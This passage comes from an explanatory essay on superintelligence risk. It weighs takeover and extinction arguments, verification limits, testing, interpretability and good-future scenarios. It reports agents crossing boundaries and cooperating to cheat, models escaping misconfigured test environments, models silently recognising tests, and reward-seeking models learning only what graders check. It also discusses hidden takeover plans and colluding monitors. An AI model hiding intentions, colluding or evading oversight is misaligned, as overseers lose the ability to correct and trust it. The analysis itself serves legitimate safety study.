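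But nothing in these reports shows an agent trying to harm people for its own ends. The cases are also a selection of the worst behaviour from an enormous number of runs, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how often agents behave like this. The cases are good evidence that capable agents sometimes cross boundaries to get a job done, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a real chance of taking over, since none of these agents had one.

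### Why kill everyone?

Even a superintelligence that sought control might not aim to kill people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on both outcomes. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He treats the loss of control as likely, and the deaths of most people, though not everyone, as possible.

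MIRI gives three reasons to expect a superintelligence to cause human extinction. People might threaten it, most obviously by building a rival. They use land, energy and materials that it could put to other uses. Its industry might also destroy their environment as a side effect, much as builders kill the weeds on a construction site without malice.

The risk that people might build a rival system is a better reason to disarm them than to kill them. They couldn't build one without chips and data centres, so a system that controlled those would be safe from rivals. It might still find killing everyone easier than guarding against them for ever. The other two reasons don't depend on people being a threat, so they lead more directly to extinction.

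One hope is that a superintelligence would prefer to trade with humans. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose a superintelligence can make a thousand machine parts an hour and a person can make one. If the superintelligence's time is better spent on research, it gains by buying parts from the person.

But Ricardo's result assumes that neither side can take what the other has. Suppose the land and electricity that keep this person alive could run a machine that makes fifty parts an hour. An owner that didn't care about people would gain more by taking them than by trading. MIRI cites the fate of horses, many of which were made into glue after cars replaced them. Trade might delay a takeover while machines still depended on human workers, but it gives no lasting protection.

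A better hope is that a superintelligence would choose to leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence able to build in space could spare the whole planet and still have almost all of that light. In a 2024 essay Yudkowsky replied that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 merely because it is a similarly tiny share of his wealth. He is right that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it up. But the man might well spend $77 on something he cared about even slightly, and people do spend money to protect animals that are of no use to them. If training left a superintelligence with even a little concern for humans, that might be enough to keep them alive.

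Yudkowsky and Soares consider such possibilities unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book, they say an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources. They add that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't meant to express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

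The step from losing control to everyone dying is the weakest in the argument. It requires a system that cares so little about people that it wouldn't accept even a tiny loss to spare them, and nobody knows whether training on human language and approval would produce such a system. This doubt should lower the estimated probability of extinction more than that of catastrophe, because people who survived only because a machine let them live would still have lost control of their future, which is itself a catastrophe.

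### Would anything stop it?

MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions, which could leave people without the warning signs that would prompt them to shut it down. MIRI also expects it to prepare many takeover attempts at once, only one of which would have to work. If 50 independent attempts each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92 per cent.

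The same arithmetic can also help the defenders. If each attempt carried a 10 per cent chance of exposure, people would almost certainly notice at least one of the 50. The outcome would then depend on how quickly they noticed and how they reacted. The 2026 record on speed is discouraging. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of its October cases as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Those agents were nowhere near superintelligent. MIRI points out that even if a cautious company reacted by stopping its own project, less cautious companies could continue theirs.

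Other AI systems might also act as a check. Irving finds some hope in this, despite his 50 per cent estimate, and gives the example of Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate. As majority leader, Johnson could decide when to call a vote, so he waited until enough of his opponents had left the chamber. This worked because none of them was as skilled as he was. An equally skilled opponent could have exposed the trick and had the rules changed. Similarly, developers might set AI systems of equal ability to watch each other and report anything suspicious to people.

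Using AI systems to monitor one another only works if the monitors don't join in the misbehavior. Agents cooperated to cheat over the summer, which suggests that developers can't assume AI systems will act as rivals, though the developers had given those agents no particular reason to report one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a tool that people can and should control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a later note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan says that even when AI does every well-defined task, people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He considers this human bottleneck essential for control because it gives people enough chances to check what is happening. But he accepts that full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could undermine this control. So a leading sceptic agrees that control could fail, and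 mainly disputes whether people have to allow full recursive self-improvement.

### Does the danger depend on speed?

A superintelligence could have the same goals, and the same reasons to take control, whether it took thirty days or thirty years to arrive. A slow takeoff might still be safer, because people would have time to find and correct mistakes. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* calls a fast takeoff the most dangerous kind for this reason. If developers need six months to notice, diagnose and fix a fault, they get ten attempts in a five-year takeoff and only one in a six-month takeoff. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's two critical October cases only months after they happened, and a takeoff lasting weeks could have been over by then.

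Some people conclude that there is little to fear without an intelligence explosion. *Why are we worried about ASI*, a forum comment, complains that when worried people are asked about a slow takeoff, they list small problems that society could handle as it does with other technologies.

Extra time helps only if people can see the faults in AI systems and correct their causes. When a reward-seeking model misbehaves, developers may train it not to do so again, and the model may learn only what the grader checks for. Repeated correction could then produce a model that passes every test and still has the wrong goal. Time can also make a system harder to remove. MIRI expects shutting AI down to become more costly as the economy comes to depend on it. People could also lose influence gradually, without a takeover.

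Noah Smith observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He doubts that this is the right focus, and there is good reason to agree. If steady progress could also lead to superintelligence, ruling out an explosion would only postpone the problem of living alongside a far more capable system.

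The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further and doubts that rogue AI should be the focus either. In a talk on why experts disagree about extinction, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, since it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. A perfectly obedient system would still give that power to whoever used it. If he is right, humans could die out even if the second premise were false, and neither a slow takeoff nor good alignment would be enough to protect them.

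A slow transition wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe. Whether people could correct a system with the wrong goals depends heavily on both how fast the transition happens and who does the work. If Narayanan is right about the human bottleneck, a five-year takeoff run entirely by machines could be more dangerous than a one-year takeoff in which people still had to understand and approve each new system.

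## Can anyone guarantee that humans will survive?

Nobody can currently guarantee that humans will survive, and in the strictest sense of "guarantee" nobody ever will. This is less damning than it sounds, because nobody can guarantee survival without superintelligence either. An engineered virus or an asteroid could kill everyone. People can still ask which weaker assurances they could get and how much each would be worth, and those questions matter more.

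### What a guarantee could mean

The strictest sense is certainty about the world: humans will survive, whatever happens. No engineer offers that for anything.

A structural engineer can prove that a bridge will stand if the steel has at least a certain strength and the traffic stays within a certain weight. Even if the proof is correct, the bridge can still fall because the supplier sent weaker steel.

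Regulators often ask for a bound on the probability of failure, such as less than one in a million per year. The bound may come from a proof, a long record of use, or both. It also depends on assumptions, usually that future conditions will resemble those in which the data were collected.

So the no-guarantee claim is trivially true of certainty. It is worth arguing about only if it also holds for proofs and bounds.

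### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) contains the best-known argument that no proof is possible. The argument uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

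The argument shows that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, it always gives a correct answer to whether running that program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, carries out some procedure that harms humans.
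3. HaltHarm harms humans if T finishes on I, and otherwise it harms nobody.
4. So asking Harm about HaltHarm reveals whether T finishes on I.
5. No program can reveal that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise. Nobody can do this for every program without a procedure that determines whether any given program would harm humans.

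Rice's theorem extends the result beyond harm to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program computes rather than how its code is written. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, a computer can count another program's lines of code, but it can't always determine whether that program ever outputs the number 7. "Never causes harm" is also such a property if harm depends only on which outputs a system gives to which inputs.

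Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a more intuitive version in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose someone writes a verifier that correctly labels every AI model as aligned or misaligned. An opponent could then build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code. The model misbehaves if the verifier labels it aligned and behaves perfectly if the verifier labels it misaligned, so the label is wrong either way.

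### What the theorem leaves open

These results are correct, but they are about a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program, which nobody needs. A cautious checker could also answer "can't tell", and its owners could refuse to run anything it didn't approve. It could avoid approving dangerous programs simply by approving nothing. The hard part is writing a safe checker that also approves something useful, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

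The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an example, shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that is unsolvable in general. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all programs of a given size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had settled the case of programs with five states, and about 40 such programs had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that case with a computer-checked proof.

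The paper anticipates this reply. It concedes that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for uses such as train scheduling, but argues that a superintelligence would be written in a fully general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. The argument about language is weak. seL4, the core of an operating system, consists of about 8,700 lines of C, a general-purpose language, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification for every input. The argument about taking the world as input is much stronger, and most of the remaining debate is about it.

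Near its end, the paper also concedes that people run billions of programs on connected computers without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, yet are confident, for practical purposes, that none will. The theorem applies equally to those programs, so it can't be what makes superintelligence more dangerous than ordinary software.

### Building systems that people can check

Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility result and conclude that developers should start from parts with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties, rather than build an arbitrary system and then try to prove it aligned. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems with provable properties.

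Halting is their main example. A standard neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always halts. If its input is also limited to L bits, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check whether a judge approves of every output. That makes alignment, as the judge defines it, decidable, but the test is impractical because even a message of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits, which allows roughly 10^301 inputs.

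An easier method is to run the judge on each output as it appears. If the judge disapproves, the system returns a harmless default answer. This design ensures that every output is acceptable without requiring anyone to understand the network.

This guarantee doesn't hold for agents, because an agent runs a network in a loop, feeding results back in until it determines that the job is done, which may never happen. If the judge examines only the final result, it may never have anything to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a counter, or something similar inside the model, that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the possible final states to about 32 so that human specialists can study each one.

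Ensuring that a system halts makes it possible to check whether the system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned, since it could do something terrible and then halt on schedule. The method also assumes that somebody has already written the judge. That is easy for a chess program, because the rules of chess define a legal move. For a superintelligence, the judge would have to determine whether an email, a chip design or a trade will contribute to a disaster, perhaps in combination with a thousand other steps that each look innocent.

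### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) presents the most developed plan for supplying what the judge lacks. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to give a sound upper bound on the chance of a violation.

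Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on a power grid. The world model would contain equations for how power lines heat up and a range of possible weather and demand. The specification might require the chance of a major overload to stay below one in 100,000 a year. The AI proposes a plan for running the grid, with evidence that the plan meets the specification, and the verifier checks the evidence. If the check fails, a simpler backup controller takes over.

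The world model can be incomplete, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. If the strongest plausible wind is 120 kilometres an hour, the model can allow for 160. The proof then covers some events that will never happen, which reduces the system's performance but not its safety.

The verifier also doesn't have to simulate every possible future. For example, if a ball rolling in a bowl starts with too little energy to reach the rim, and friction means that its energy can only fall, it will never escape, whatever path it takes. Engineers use the term Lyapunov function for a quantity that plays the role of energy in this argument. Finding one for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI could find it and a small, trusted program could check it.

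This answers part of the halting problem argument, because Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that anyone predicting harm would have to simulate the program. But the bowl proof requires knowing the shape of the bowl.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson challenges that part of the plan. He argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly.

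Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. This didn't show that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor was defective. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

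Many of the threats that worry people most are also far too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, Dickson argues, someone would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, thinks proofs about DNA would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

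A reader of Dickson's essay calls this a straw man because supporters of verification had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Comparing a sequence with a list doesn't require simulating a body. Dickson also says advocates mostly hope to prove failure rates of zero, but the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly allows an upper bound on the probability.

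The narrower guarantees look achievable, but they cover only what is on the list, and a superintelligence is the sort of adversary that would find a pathogen missing from it.

Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed proofs as the only path to controllable AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that the halting problem doesn't matter because engineers would design systems to be verifiable, and that physicists already have a complete account of the laws governing everyday life. Another commenter answered that engineers seldom start from those laws and instead use rough approximations that vary by application, test them by experiment, and overbuild to allow for what they have missed.

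The objection in that discussion that seems hardest to answer involves only software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet, she would have to specify every way the rest of the world might break. If she can't do this for computers, whose behaviour is exact, she has little hope of doing it for people.

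### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded the plan since 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so it made more sense to build better tools than to train specialised AI to use them. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan by the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, moves £18 million from machine learning to those tools. It also reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will start with cybersecurity, where it aims to make society more resilient,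 and is due to end in late 2027.

The programme has not conceded Dickson's case, since its stated reasons for the change are the pace of AI and the state of politics. But it now concentrates on software, where his objections are weakest, because software can be modelled almost perfectly and verified software has done well in practice. Ammann points to an American defence project in which components including seL4 withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a helicopter.

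The revised plan acknowledges that doubt remains. As machines take over proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to check. The plan also lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, although its method doesn't require anyone to trust them blindly.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

In October 2026 machines made a large advance in proving properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines and show that the programs make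 no memory errors on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

An input of 64 megabytes contains more than 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has over 160 million digits. No amount of testing could cover them all, but the proofs do, which makes them a guarantee under their stated assumptions. By late 2026, such proofs had become practical for ordinary software.

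Such proofs could help contain an AI system by removing one of the usual ways to break out of a computer, but not the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. Even a flawless proof wouldn't have prevented these incidents if it assumed there was no connection.

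Specifications are also harder to automate than proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version of the false claim was provable, and a proof checker would have passed it.

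Tolmach and Klaus describe another test, in which AI-written specifications of real software scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the code. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that people still need experts, but the figures come from other researchers.

This is why the year's mathematical proofs are a poor model for proofs of safety. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence or two and mathematicians agree on what it means, so anyone who doubts a formal version can compare it with the original. People have no such agreement on what "this system will not cause the death or disempowerment of humanity" means. Better AI may help them define it, but they would then have to decide whether to trust a definition of harm from the kind of system they wanted to check.

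### Three million clean trials

If nobody can prove that a system is safe, people might instead bound its failure rate by running it many times. If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Observing n trials without a failure rules out a given p with 95 per cent confidence if this chance is no more than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

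At 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million. If each trial lasted a day, 3 million trials would take one system about 8,200 years, or 10,000 copies working in parallel 300 days. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. And 95 per cent confidence is modest for something this important, since a system with a failure rate of one in a million would still pass the 3-million-trial test about one time in twenty. Reducing that chance of passing to one in a million would take nearly 14 million clean trials.

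The failure rate is also per trial, and a system in use keeps facing new trials. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a day that could each end in catastrophe, and gets one in a million of them wrong. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 31 per cent in the first year and 97 per cent over ten years. Keeping the ten-year risk below 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 360 million, and demonstrating that rate would take more than a billion trials without a failure.

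A large AI company could run a billion trials of some kinds, but the trials have to be representative, meaning that the system faces the same conditions in the same proportions as it will in use. The count also restarts with each new version of the system. In a fast takeoff, with a new generation every few weeks, each generation would be replaced before it had built up much of a record.

A more serious problem is that a test can't include a real opportunity to take control of the world. This is the point of MIRI's board-game analogy. Suppose people think there is a 90 per cent chance that a system is safe and a 10 per cent chance that it is waiting for such an opportunity. Both kinds of system would pass every test without that opportunity, so the chances would still be 90 and 10 after 3 million clean trials, or 3 billion.

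There is some evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. This means those trials weren't representative of real use, though it isn't a sign of bad intentions.

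Safety is even harder to establish from a track record when failure is irreversible. If the first failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it as investigators learn from air crashes, and anyone alive to count past failures will always count zero. Treating humanity's whole future with superintelligence as one trial doesn't help either, because one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

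Testing is still valuable because it catches ordinary faults, and small failures can warn of larger ones. Engineers rarely rely on the number of successful tests alone. They accept a new wing after a limited number of tests because they understand how metal bends and cracks. People would need to understand how an AI system works to get similar confidence in it from a feasible number of tests.

### Looking inside the model

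Interpretability research tries to understand AI systems by studying what happens inside their neural networks. If researchers could read a system's goals directly, they could tell a safe system from one that is behaving well only until it can seize power, without having to give it a real chance to do so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one of the more promising methods. While a model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers. They trained one copy of the model to describe such a list in ordinary words, and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the numbers. They used this method to detect the unspoken belief about being tested. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other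 methods.

A guarantee would require something closer to a full account of the network. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of proofs, describes a small success. An automated method extracted the procedure that a network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as an ordinary program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The speaker acknowledges that addition is a toy problem, and nobody has done anything comparable for a leading language model.

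The leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team would turn to solving practical problems instead. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors on its products based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

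That statement comes from people with strong reason to think well of their own tools, and it concerns models well short of superintelligence. Lindsey also worries that an easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, is getting worse. Developers can often catch misbehaviour this way, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

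A tool that works some of the time can show that a model is dangerous, but it is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because when it finds no danger, it may have missed something.

### Putting the evidence together

A safety case, the structured argument that other dangerous industries rely on, can combine all these kinds of evidence. It divides a broad claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe in this use over the next year", into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with tests, proofs or records. Reviewers can then challenge any step they find weak.

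For an AI system, the top claim can rest on the system being unable to cause a catastrophe, on safeguards that would stop it, or on its having no inclination to try. Cases for present models rely heavily on the first of these. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but those models still had serious limitations. A superintelligence would by definition be able to cause a catastrophe, so the case would have to rest on its safeguards and goals. Proofs can support parts of the safeguards, but they can't cover the people who operate them, whom the system might persuade. Evidence about goals would have to come from behavioural tests and interpretability, which have the weaknesses already described.

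A safety case can also be wrong as a whole. Suppose the calculated chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the true chance is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from possible error in the argument, so lowering the calculated figure further would barely reduce it. Independent review would help more if the reviewers could see the evidence, but the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed show how hard that access can be to arrange.

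Even a sound safety case would cover only one system. If ten developers each built a superintelligence with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and those chances were independent, the combined risk would be nearly 10 per cent. Omohundro's designs for lasting safety require every AI in the world to run on a single proven infrastructure. When a critic pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own machinery somewhere out of reach, he agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. He expects the risk to be highest in the years before the infrastructure exists.

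## Are there persuasive scenarios in which humans live well with superintelligence?

Plenty of people have described good futures with advanced AI, so the missing-scenario claim is false if it means that nobody has tried. The more serious version is that none of the descriptions is persuasive. The requirements for a persuasive scenario come down to three tests:

1. Path: real governments, companies and voters might take the steps that lead to it.
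2. Stability: once people reach the good state, it lasts without needing constant luck or universal good behaviour.
3. Place: it gives humans with different tastes a position they would accept.

The scenarios differ mainly in how people and machines live together. AI might serve people, guard them, trade with them under a common law or merge with them. People might also delay superintelligence until they are ready for it.

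### AI as a servant

The best-known account of obedient AI is *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei, who heads a company trying to build it. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Over five to ten years, it helps people defeat most diseases and lift billions out of poverty. In his dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, which would multiply their output about sixfold in a decade.

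He thinks physical limits set a minimum time for some projects, however intelligent the AI. This makes the scientific part of his path more believable than most. The political part is weaker. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, so he relies on a coalition of democracies that gets ahead in AI and then offers other countries a share of the benefits if they stop competing. That would require governments to act quickly, but Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act.

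Amodei treats how people will support themselves as a harder problem than how they will find meaning. People will keep their jobs for a while, he argues, because even if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent becomes more valuable. He expects AI eventually to become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds and the present economic system stops making sense. He mentions a basic income, and an economy of AI systems that distribute resources to humans, but thinks the answer will be stranger and is "something no one today has done a good job of envisioning". So Amodei, who wrote the leading optimistic scenario, accepts that nobody has yet described a persuasive one for the economy.

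His scenario also covers only the first decade after AI overtakes Nobel laureates, and includes little about living with a superintelligence as far above people as people are above mice.

### AI as a guardian

The physicist Max Tegmark sketched a dozen possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and in several of them a superintelligence looks after people without taking their orders. His "benevolent dictator" runs the world openly. It divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as learning, art or religion, and lets people move between them. His "protector god" hides, and intervenes so subtly that many people doubt it exists. It has to allow some suffering it could prevent, because constant rescues would reveal its existence. His "gatekeeper" does little except stop anyone from building another superintelligence.

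These futures seem stable, since a guardian this powerful could defeat any rival. But the same power means that nobody could correct the guardian if its idea of human welfare were slightly wrong. Tegmark also says more about what these futures would be like than about how to reach them, and it is hard to imagine today's governments agreeing to appoint a dictator of any kind.

Many people would refuse to live under a superintelligence, however comfortably, because they want to run their own societies. A guardian with a narrow job might be easier to accept. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers one for space, modelled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. On Earth a state can punish an aggressor afterwards, but if someone conquered a distant galaxy, the neighbours might not find out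 for millions of years, so the enforcer would have to be there from the start.

### Humans and AI as parties under law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how people and AI systems could avoid conflict even if alignment fails and the systems' goals differ from people's.

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to analyze conflict between humans and AI. With no legal protection, an AI system with unwelcome goals can expect people to switch it off or retrain it, and people can expect it to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A human promise not to interfere wouldn't help much, because people would gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts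 and sue. Both sides could then profit from trade year after year, and a side that attacked would lose all the later profits.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose trade with people brings an AI system gains worth 2 units a year, and it values each year's gains 5 per cent less than the previous year's. The total value of trade is then 2/0.05 = 40 units. If the system could expect to gain 25 units by attacking, it does better not to attack. But if machines become able to make most of what it buys from people, the gains from trade might fall to 1 unit a year. Their total value would then be 20 units, less than the 25 it could expect from attacking.

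So this protection, like trade in general, weakens as machines stop needing people. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that it might last longer because machines would need property law among themselves, and a precedent for robbing the weak would threaten many of them too. That might help, but settler societies took land from indigenous peoples for centuries while protecting the settlers' own titles.

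### Merging with machines

People could avoid the problem of living alongside superintelligence by merging with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will start connecting their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s and will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

If the brain stays much as it is, a millionfold expansion means the machine part does nearly all the thinking. Some people would still regard the result as themselves, much as an adult identifies with the child they once were, while others would see a machine with a person attached. People who declined to merge would also need some other protection.

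Superintelligence could also arrive well before the technology that was supposed to let people keep up with it. Amodei thinks the obstacles to copying a human mind into a computer are so large that, even with powerful AI to help, it probably lies beyond his ten-year window. Humans who merged with machines might still need rules to protect them from purely artificial minds, which could be faster because they wouldn't have to wait for signals from living tissue.

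### Plan A

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. They call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told reporters that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

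In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains its main rule: America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically. After several frightening episodes, the two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training better models, up to a shared capability limit that rises in both countries at once.

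In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by people and by AI from other companies and countries. In about 2040, once the researchers are very sure alignment has worked, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" over to AI. Human leaders still make policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to help with a coup. Superintelligence follows soon after.

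Astral Codex Ten also explains why the plan doesn't allow a much longer delay. Arms treaties tend to lapse. A secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might succeed in somewhat more than a decade. Cheating also gets easier to hide as computing gets cheaper.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, what living through this would be like. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, but he expects Americans to feel enormously rich, with robots building new homes and a citizen's dividend replacing wages. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for extreme deflation. The scenario caps economic growth at one doubling a year, so much of this 64-fold rise must reflect falling prices or a larger share of output going to the dividend. Kokotajlo is less sure about social life. He expects old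 ideologies to wither and new ones to replace them, at a pace limited by how fast people think.

Plan A has a clearer path than any other scenario, but its authors put the chance that the world follows it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

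One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the politics needed more work. He argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate with China. He added that voters would find a takeover easier to understand.

The agreement could also break down halfway. By then the world would have many more chips than when the agreement began, so a renewed race would be faster than the one it stopped. Kokotajlo proposes that, if the agreement collapses, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed. Each side would have to trust that this would happen during a crisis.

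### Who gets the galaxies?

Plan A's epilogue describes life after superintelligence, when people receive shares of the resources of space and can sell them. Those who were rich on Earth could therefore end up with many galaxies each. Everyone else would be wealthy by today's standards but permanently poorer than that group.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* rejects this, though its author would be grateful for the scenario as a whole and ranks it among the best 5 per cent of likely futures. The essay objects that resources would buy more than luxuries. If a mind's lifespan depends on its energy supply, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The essay compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary people received shares and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control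 within a decade.

One proposed remedy is to ban the sale of these shares, as many countries ban the sale of organs. Another is to leave most of space unallocated for later generations to divide. Both seem feasible in a world that has carried out the rest of Plan A. The dispute shows how hard the place test is, because even people who agree on nearly every step can disagree about whether the resulting world is fair.

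### The other happy ending

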